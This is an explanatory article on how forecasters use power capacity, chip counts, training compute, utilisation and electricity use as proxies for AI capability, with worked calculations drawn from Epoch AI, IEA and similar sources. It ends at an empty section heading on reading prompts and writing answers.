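# Compute, energy and data as proxies for AI progress

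## What is measured: power, computation, data and capability

In artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting, a proxy is a quantity that researchers measure because what AI systems can do is hard to measure or predict directly. The usual proxies are inputs: the electric power that data centres can draw, the number of specialised chips inside them, the amount of arithmetic used to make a model, and the amount of text the model learns from. A forecaster projects one of these forward and infers how capable AI will be in a future year. That inference requires several conversions, whose rates differ between companies and change over time.

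### Why forecasters count inputs

Outsiders can count the inputs to AI. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI, tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, and estimates how many chips each vendor sells. These inputs have also grown at fairly steady rates. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train a leading language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. *AI scaling*, a running collection of Epoch AI's findings, puts the doubling time at nine months for new computing capacity worldwide and seven months for the largest single data centre. Builders plan such sites years ahead, so Epoch AI can extend its single-site figures through 2028.

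Capability has no natural unit. A test score of 80% is better than one of 40%, but nobody can say it represents twice the skill, since the remaining questions may be far harder than the ones already solved. Benchmarks, the standard sets of problems researchers use to compare models, also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The best models then score near the maximum, and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

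### Power, energy and computation

Power is a rate, measured in watts, and energy is power multiplied by time. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records, the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. It would use 26.4 gigawatt-hours of energy if it drew that much power for a full day. Forecasters usually quote power capacity because it limits how many chips a site can run at once. At New Carlisle, the limit is about 700,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, based on its peak specification, and is a common unit for adding up different chips.

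The chips do arithmetic. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these that a machine performs per second. The word "compute" causes confusion because it can mean either an amount of computation, in FLOP, or the capacity to perform it, in FLOP/s. The two are related in the same way as distance and speed. A machine that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s for one day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this amount as its unit of compute.

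### What it takes to train a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. One collection of web text that Kaplan and colleagues used held 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion of them.

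Training sets the model's parameters, and inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training begins with pretraining, in which a program goes through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the program reinforces whatever produced the successful attempts. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), pretraining supplies the knowledge and the later stages make it accessible.

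For a dense model, one in which every parameter acts on every token, a simple rule gives the FLOP that pretraining takes:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting operations, as Kaplan and colleagues did. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes a backward pass at roughly twice that cost, which adds 4. Inference needs only the forward pass and costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

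Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

A machine sustaining 10^15 FLOP/s would need almost 19 years to train Chinchilla, and a thousand such machines would need about a week. Running the finished model takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 850 times as much as Chinchilla's.

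The rule is a good approximation. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations individually for six models of up to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times the rule's estimates. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP and their fuller count gives 6.3 × 10^23. Many recent models are also not dense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a mixture-of-experts model has a routing step that activates only a few of many parallel sub-networks for each token, so the total number of parameters can grow tenfold or more with nearly the same computation per token. For such a model, *N* has to be the number of active parameters, because using the total would badly overestimate the training compute.

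### Three measures of the result

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining. In Raschka's example, the model is given the first three words of "I really like chocolate", and its loss on the last word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The loss on a test text, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all its tokens, and lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed this loss as a common measure for AI developers and published OpenAI's own record on a fixed sample of code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that the loss in that record fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since.

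The Epoch Capabilities Index measures performance on tasks instead. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, using models that have taken several benchmarks to compare the benchmarks with each other. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it is used to rank students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using an S-shaped curve in which the expected score rises as capability increases relative to difficulty. A single number can summarize performance across benchmarks because models that do well on one mostly do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73.

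The scale is a convention. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set it so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than 130. One has to look at a benchmark to see what a few points amount to. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5 nano (139 on the index) solved 8% and GPT-5 mini (142) solved 19%.

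Time horizon measures capability in a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The frontier time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026), David Rein of METR discussed a later figure of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, warns against misreading the time horizon as how long a model can work unattended. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of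 AI time horizons*, found from 228 tasks and 26 models that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

A scaling law is a formula that connects inputs to loss. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the loss of each, and fit a curve. The general form that Hoffmann and colleagues used is

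$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss. *E* is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third is the loss added by having a finite amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28 from more than 400 training runs. With these values, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

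Diminishing returns means that each further multiplication of the inputs by the same amount buys a smaller fall in loss. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens, again and again from Chinchilla's starting point, gives these values:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss from the formula | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.937 | |
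| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.890 | 0.046 |
| 280 billion | 5.6 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 1.853 | 0.038 |
| 560 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.822 | 0.030 |

Each row uses four times as much computation as the one above it and yields about four-fifths of the previous improvement. Increasing only one input is less effective. With the text held at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would get no lower than about 1.85. The table's 280-billion-parameter model reaches that figure with four times the text.

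The formula does not include performance on tasks, so it cannot be used to predict how useful the next 0.03 fall in loss would be. A small fall in loss could come with a large gain on tasks. The formula's constants also depend on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so models from two companies with the same loss of 1.85 need not be equally good.

### The chain from power to capability

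Power runs chips, and the chips perform usable FLOP. A company allocates a share of those FLOP to a given purpose, such as one training run. Effective compute is the physical compute used in training, adjusted for better methods that get more out of each FLOP. Effective compute and data together determine the loss. The loss, along with any gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute, determines performance on tasks.

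As far as effective compute, the chain is a product:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = P \times h \times F \times u \times s \times t \times a$$

The values below use the New Carlisle site. Those for *u*, *s* and *t* are assumptions for the sake of the example.

| Symbol | Factor | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | power capacity | 1.1 × 10^9 watts |
| *h* | H100-equivalents per watt | 0.00064, or 700,000 in all |
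| *F* | peak FLOP/s of one H100, 16-bit arithmetic | about 10^15 |
| *u* | utilisation, the share of peak that does useful work for the model | 0.4 |
| *s* | share of the site's chips on this run | 0.5 |
| *t* | length of the run | 90 days, or 7.8 × 10^6 seconds |
| *a* | gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year | 1, taking the present as reference |

The product is about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly twice the Grok 4 run. If utilisation is 0.3 and the company gives the run only a quarter of the site, the product drops to 4 × 10^26 FLOP at the same power capacity.

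The last two links, from effective compute to loss and from loss to tasks, are fitted curves rather than strict factors, because doubling the computation doubles neither loss nor capability. A proxy still works only while everything after it in the chain, including these two links, stays stable or changes predictably.

Some factors change too slowly to matter much. For the 22 models with usable estimates, Epoch AI found that utilisation rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, while training compute grew fivefold. A factor that changes quickly can still be manageable if it changes regularly. The gain from algorithmic progress has been large. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found in small-scale experiments that between 2019 and 2025 better data made the same amount of compute 12 times as effective, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as effective.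 A forecast that leaves *a* at 1 will be far too low, while one that extrapolates *a* depends on the trend continuing.

Other factors change with little warning. According to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are programs built around a model that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting chips would have missed much of that growth in agent capacity.

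Proxies closer to capability require fewer error-prone conversions, but they become available later. Planners know a data centre's power capacity years before it opens. A model's loss is known only after training, and companies rarely publish it, as Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when releasing Anthropic's. Loss is also an incomplete proxy for capability because it does not reflect the reinforcement-learning stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap that *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes largely to reinforcement learning.

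## From electric power to installed chips

The number of chips a company can run, in H100-equivalents, is its power capacity multiplied by the number it can run per watt. Utilities meter power and satellites can photograph the equipment, but published gigawatt figures refer to very different stages of a project.

### Announced, contracted, energised and drawn power

Announced power is the capacity a developer intends to build. Contracted power is the capacity it has signed for with a utility, power producer or cloud company. Energised power is what a site can draw today, with its supply connected and cooling running. Drawn power is what the equipment consumes at a given moment.

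Far more power capacity is announced than reaches any later stage. In Texas, large users waiting for a grid connection had requested about 63 GW in December 2024, three-quarters of it for data centres, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics. The IEA reports that the queue grew to 130 GW four months later and to over 230 GW by January 2026. Demand in the whole state has never exceeded 85 GW, and the IEA does not expect developers to build all of these projects.

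A contract for electricity can be signed years before the electricity reaches a chip. By the end of 2025 data-centre companies had agreements covering 45 GW from small modular reactors, and the IEA expects the first of those projects around 2030. Transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five. A grid connection can take five to ten years in many places.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates how much power a site can draw once it is running by measuring chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images, then compares the results with permits and company statements. The sites it tracked took, or were due to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. Large sites open in stages, and companies do not always make the stages clear. Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents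 in October 2025 and 560,000 in April 2026, and Epoch AI listed it at 1.1 million for July. Counting a site's final capacity from its opening day will date that capacity a year or more too early.

The power a data centre draws is lower still. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that operators fill data centres gradually and often request a bigger grid connection than they need at first. The load in an AI data centre can also swing by more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second. The load factor is the ratio of average draw to capacity. A 1.1 GW site with a load factor of 0.8 (a value assumed here) would use about 7.7 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The data file for the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives load factors by region, alongside installed capacity and consumption, because neither quantity can be used to estimate the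 other without them.

### From the site's power to the chip's

Some of a site's power goes to cooling and electrical losses instead of computing equipment. Epoch AI puts total facility power at about 1.3 times the power capacity of the computing equipment, a ratio called power usage effectiveness. A site with 1,000 MW of facility power can therefore support about 770 MW of servers and network equipment.

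The AI chips get only part of that. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that less than half of the power an AI data centre consumes goes to the chips. In the 1,000 MW example that is under 500 MW, which leaves at least 270 MW for ordinary processors, memory, networking and other server parts. Dividing a site's power by a chip's rated wattage therefore gives far too many chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, but a data centre needs roughly twice that for each one.

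Colossus 1, an earlier site xAI built in Memphis, is a useful check because its chip count and power are both on record. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) reports 200,000 chips and 300 MW in March 2025, or 1,500 watts per chip. Epoch AI's records list about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the site at that time, so the power per H100-equivalent was also about 1,500 watts.

Newer chips draw more power, and designers pack them more tightly. According to the IEA, the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. Computation per chip has grown faster than power per chip, so each watt supports more FLOP/s. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improved by 40% a year, a rate that doubles efficiency in about two years. It found a 26% yearly improvement for a broader set of chips, which doubles efficiency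 in about three years.

### OpenAI's disclosed capacity

OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which grew from 0.2 to 0.6 GW during 2024 and had reached 1.9 GW when 2025 ended. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures to chips, using the specifications of Nvidia's main AI chips and servers and an assumed mix of chip generations for each year.

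| End of year | Power capacity | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent | Growth in power | Growth in computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | 2,000 | | |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | 1,500 | 3.0× | 4.0× |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | about 1,100 | 3.2× | 4.3× |

OpenAI's electric power grew about threefold a year and its computing capacity about fourfold. Over the two years, power grew 9.5-fold and computing capacity 17-fold, so a forecaster who tracked only power would have missed almost half of the growth in computing capacity.

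However, Epoch AI inferred the chip figures from the power figures, so the fall in watts per H100-equivalent mostly reflects its assumptions about the chip mix and isn't independent evidence about OpenAI's hardware. If OpenAI had still needed 1,500 watts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, its 1.9 GW would have supported 1.3 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.7 million. Rounding also matters, at least for the first row. The disclosed 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, which is 1,500 to 2,500 watts for each of the 100,000 H100-equivalents.

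OpenAI's spending provides a cross-check on the chip estimate. Media reports put its spending on cloud computing in 2025 at $16 billion, and Epoch AI found that, at plausible rental prices, this would pay for a broadly similar number of chips. If OpenAI's capacity grew at a constant percentage rate from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during the year, the average was about 900,000, or 7.9 billion chip-hours. Spending of $16 billion then implies a price of about $2 per chip-hour. At $3, the same budget would have paid for an average of only 610,000 H100-equivalents. The check is useful because it uses different evidence, but outsiders don't know the price OpenAI pays, so it supports the estimate only to within a factor of perhaps 1.5.

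OpenAI's figures presumably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks these might add around 25%, and 50% at most.

OpenAI's conversion rate does not apply to other companies. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's rate of 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent, that is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. But Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium chips, and the New Carlisle site uses 1.1 GW for 700,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 1,600 watts each. At that rate, 1.4 GW supports only about 900,000. Epoch AI cautiously estimates "1 million or more".

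The rate will not hold for later years either. OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an illustration. At the 2025 rate, 12 GW would power about 11 million H100-equivalents. If watts per H100-equivalent keep falling as they did in the table, it would power about 19 million, nearly as many as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

### How fast installed capacity is growing

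The record for computing capacity at a single site rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, at Google's Papillion site, to 760,000 in May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus. By November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2. This record doubled every seven months, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in power capacity. Computing capacity therefore grew about 3.3-fold a year and power capacity about 2.3-fold, so computing capacity per watt at the largest sites improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

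Over a longer period the improvement looks slower. Pilz and colleagues studied 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that performance doubled every nine months while power needs doubled every year. Performance per watt therefore grew by a factor of about 1.26 a year, the same as the rate for the broader set of chips. OpenAI's table gives about 1.34. Over five years, an annual factor of 1.26 compounds to 3.2 and one of 1.4 compounds to 5.4, so a forecaster who perfectly predicted the gigawatts in 2030 would still be unsure of the number of H100-equivalents by a factor of 1.7.

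Builders' plans point towards the upper end. Epoch AI lists Meta's Hyperion site at 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, and Ostrovsky gives 1.7 GW for the first phase of a new Meta data centre due in early 2028, apparently the same site. Together, these figures imply about 460 watts per H100-equivalent, well under half of OpenAI's figure for 2025. Part of the drop could come from differences in what the power figures cover, since the 1.7 GW may or may not include cooling.

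Epoch AI's site records cover 86 data centres with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, so estimating the world total requires counting the chips that vendors sell. Epoch AI finds that new capacity has doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first reached customers in volume. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appear in its accounts.

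The computing capacity sold can grow faster than the number of chips sold. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000. Their combined computing capacity grew more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the capacity of that quarter's shipments at a tenth of the total for all AI chips sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

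### Chips sold and chips running

That end-2025 total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, but not all of them were running. Each chip must first be shipped, built into a server, installed and connected. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The delay between a recorded sale and a running chip can be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia may record the sale when a server manufacturer buys the chip, before any data centre has received it.

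Epoch AI accounts for the delay between sale and installation by using the sales total from an earlier date. If chips take one quarter to enter service, the capacity operating at the end of 2025 equals the capacity sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents. If they take two quarters, it is about 12 million. The length of the delay matters because the stock of AI chips is growing so fast. It tripled in 2025, and the last two quarters of sales made up 40% of all the capacity ever sold. Uncertainty about the delay also affects estimates of any company's share of world capacity, because the operating total is the denominator.

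A forecast that treats sold chips as running chips dates operating capacity three to six months too early. This has little effect on the growth rate as long as the delay stays constant. But operating capacity will grow faster than sales for a while if installation speeds up, as it did at CoreWeave, and slower if finished chips have to wait for power.

### Power for training runs in 2030

The same conversion also works in reverse, from computation to power. With EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI projected the power that the largest single training run will draw in 2030 and arrived at 4 to 16 GW. When they made the projection, the largest runs drew just over 100 MW. The method divides the growth of training compute by the two things that hold power down:

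$$\text{growth in power} = \frac{\text{growth in training compute}}{\text{growth in energy efficiency} \times \text{growth in run length}}$$

A longer run needs less power because it spreads the same FLOP over more days. Training compute had grown 4- to 5-fold a year, efficiency by up to 40% and run length by 26% to 50%. With the midpoints for compute and run length and 40% for efficiency, power demand grows each year by a factor of 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.38), or about 2.3. This is close to the 2.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI observed directly. But many runs now last more than 100 days, and developers do not want them to last much longer because methods keep improving in the meantime. If run length grows by only 15% a year, power demand grows about 2.8-fold a year.

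Epoch AI and EPRI chose a range of 2.2 to 2.9. Compounded annually over five years, 2.2 becomes about 52 and 2.9 about 205, so the high end of the projection is about four times the low end. They also noted that a limit on run length might slow the growth of training compute instead of pushing developers to build bigger clusters, in which case the power would not be needed. They did not model whether suppliers could deliver the power.

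This projection assumes that training compute keeps growing 4- to 5-fold a year and derives the gigawatts from that growth. Converting the gigawatts back into FLOP would only reproduce the assumption, so the projection is not independent evidence about future computation.

### Electricity use, and why it rises while energy per task falls

The IEA forecasts energy use and gives its figures in TWh per year. It estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The agency's newest figure, reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), is roughly 1,000 TWh. Most of the 2025 total was not for AI. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) breaks it into 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres and 330 TWh for the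 rest, which handle things like email and video streaming. AI-focused data centres are projected to use 465 TWh by 2030, about half of the 950 TWh total.

Dividing 155 TWh by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of about 18 GW. This is roughly what 16 million H100-equivalents would need at 1,100 watts each, so the electricity and chip estimates of the industry's size are roughly consistent, although the chip figure is year-end capacity and the electricity figure is an average over the year. Estimates of electricity use are also imprecise. S&P Global's total for all data centres in 2025 is about 60% above the IEA's. Our World in Data attributes almost two-thirds of the gap to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA excludes, and says the rest is probably due to method, since S&P starts from installed capacity and has to assume how heavily operators use it.

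The two kinds of estimate differ much more on growth. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled. Even with a 40% gain in efficiency, tripling capacity would double power use. Installation delays and older equipment in the IEA's category may explain some of the remaining gap. The IEA's central case has yearly shipments of AI chips rising 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. If the capacity sold kept growing 2.5-fold a year over that period, it would rise nearly 100-fold, and each chip would have to become about 44 times as powerful to match the IEA's shipment forecast, so that growth rate and the forecast cannot both be right. The IEA expects shortages to hold back growth in the near term, including a shortage of memory chips that limits the world to about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Our World in Data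 mentions that some critics consider the agency among the most conservative forecasters of AI demand.

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling by at least a factor of ten a year. A typical text query now takes about 0.3 watt-hours, and replacing every conventional internet search with one would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, concludes that text generation alone cannot account for the projected growth in electricity use. That growth depends on new uses that need much more energy.

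Total energy is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task. The tenfold fall applies only to a task that stays the same, but the tasks people use AI for have changed. An agent's request that involves reasoning uses about 50 watt-hours, over 150 times as much as a text query. Suppose users send 100 text queries, which use 30 watt-hours in all, and then 10 of the 100 become agent requests of this kind. The total rises to 527 watt-hours, almost 18 times as much, with no increase in the number of requests. If every task then became ten times as efficient, the total would still be 53 watt-hours, well above the original 30. The number of requests has also grown, as major AI companies reported three times as many active users over the past year. Ostrovsky notes that developers also use part of each efficiency gain for larger models, which attract more customers.

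This makes total electricity use a poor guide to how much work AI systems do. If energy per task falls tenfold in a year, the same terawatt-hour can power ten times as many tasks of the same kind. More efficient chips account for a factor of only about 1.4. The remaining factor of about seven must come from smaller or better-designed models and from getting more useful work out of each chip. Neither electricity use nor a count of H100-equivalents captures those gains.

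## From chip specifications to usable computation

An H100-equivalent is based on the peak FLOP/s in a manufacturer's specifications, which no real program reaches. Well-run training typically gets 35% to 50% of that peak, and generating text can get far less. The shortfall also differs between chips, so a chip with 2.5 times the peak FLOP/s of an H100 can be about 25 times as good at running agents.

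### Why chips fall short of their peak

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and arithmetic with fewer bits is faster but less precise. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. It has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia added in its next generation. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 16-bit and 8-bit speeds twice as high as these, with a note that they apply only with sparsity, when half of the model's parameters are zero in a regular pattern. Language-model training rarely meets that condition.

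Comparing chips across number formats can produce large errors. Nvidia's GB300 system links 72 chips in one rack, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists it at 1.08 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, or 1.5 × 10^16 per chip. That per-chip figure is 15 times the H100's 16-bit figure. When both chips use 8-bit arithmetic, the ratio is 2.5, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

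A chip also has to fetch numbers from memory before it can compute with them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can fetch them, in bytes per second. A rack of GB200s, the model before the GB300, can fetch 576 terabytes per second and perform 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. A program must therefore perform 1,250 operations for every byte it fetches to keep the rack's arithmetic circuits busy. When a dense model writes one token for one user, the program fetches each half-byte parameter and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is 4 operations per byte, so the circuits would be busy about 0.3% of the time.

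The remedy is to use each fetched parameter for many tokens at once. Pretraining can do this because the program already has all the text and can process thousands of tokens together. To do the same, a company serving a model has to put many users' requests into one batch. Faster arithmetic does not help when memory bandwidth is the constraint. The GB300 rack, for example, has 50% more 4-bit FLOP/s than the GB200 rack but the same memory bandwidth.

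The largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers split them across many chips, which exchange intermediate results as they compute. The speed of the links between chips can matter as much as the chips themselves. Nexithon Technologies reports an Epoch AI estimate that a Blackwell Ultra chip can handle about 1.9 times as much agent work in a 72-chip GB300 rack as in a group of eight.

Chips also spend time waiting for each other. If a developer divides a model's layers between groups of chips, the later groups are idle until the earlier ones pass on their first results. Any step that all the chips must finish together takes as long as the slowest chip needs.

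Breakdowns also reduce usable computation. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, on up to 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. Training still made progress more than 90% of the time, because Meta's engineers saved the run's state often and had automated most of the recovery. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

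### Utilisation in published training runs

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) combines most of these losses into one number. It is the FLOP that training the model requires, divided by the FLOP the chips could have performed at their peak in the same time:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{6 \times N \times D}{\text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{seconds}}$$

The numerator of model FLOPs utilization (MFU) excludes repeated work. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later, which keeps the chips busy without raising MFU.

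Google introduced the measure in its 2022 report on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and reported 46% for PaLM, 21% for GPT-3 and 33% for Gopher. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, with the lowest value in the stage that used very long texts. CoreWeave has reported more than 50% on chips of the H100's generation, compared with 35% to 45% in typical public benchmarks. Poorly optimised work can fall to 10% or 20%. MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark whose newest results are from November 2026, instead measures how fast a system trains a model to a target accuracy.

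Published utilization figures usually describe a run while it is going well. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens and lists 30.84 million chip-hours for it. By the 6*ND* rule, the training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 35% of what the chips could have done in those hours. Meta reports utilization of 38% to 43%. Restarts probably explain some of the difference, and the chip-hours may include work after pretraining.

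Utilisation also depends on which peak speed it is measured against. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that pretraining its DeepSeek-V3 model took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 35% of what the chips could have done in that time at their 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and the run achieved only 17% of the 8-bit peak. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who multiplies the 8-bit peak by 35% will overestimate the run's compute by a factor of two.

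### A worked training run

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic:

$$10^5 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (8.64 \times 10^6) \approx 3.4 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The same chips over the same 100 days could give very different totals:

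| Utilisation | Training compute against the 16-bit peak (FLOP) | Training compute against the 8-bit peak (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| 30% | 2.6 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 3.4 × 10^26 | 6.8 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 4.3 × 10^26 | 8.5 × 10^26 |

The highest total is five times the lowest, though few real runs would reach the bottom right of the table. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the peak, but some steps still need more precision and the delays between chips do not halve, so utilisation against the new peak tends to drop. At DeepSeek-V3's utilisation of 17%, the 8-bit run would total about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than the 16-bit run at 40%.

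For a single well-documented pretraining run, the error from utilisation is modest. If the estimate assumes 40% and the true figure is 30% or 50%, the computed total is off by at most a third. Not knowing the number format can add a further error of a factor of two.

### Reinforcement learning uses chips differently

Unlike pretraining, which uses existing text, reinforcement learning requires the model to generate its attempts one token at a time before the program can adjust the parameters. Memory bandwidth limits how fast the model can do this. Attempts also vary in length, and many chips sit idle if the program waits for the longest ones before updating the model.

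Suppose, for illustration, that the chips run at 5% of their peak while the model generates text and at 40% while it trains on that text. Generation takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training takes 6. Time is proportional to FLOP divided by utilisation, so generation takes 2 / 0.05 = 40 units of time and training takes 6 / 0.4 = 15. Generation therefore accounts for 73% of the time but only a quarter of the FLOP, and overall utilisation is 8 / 55, or about 15%.

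An outsider who multiplied the chips' peak FLOP/s by the length of this run and the usual 40% utilization would overestimate its training compute almost threefold. The error grows as developers move more of their training from pretraining to reinforcement learning. This shift also makes bandwidth and memory more important to a chip's training performance, for which FLOP/s used to be a fairly good guide.

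### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

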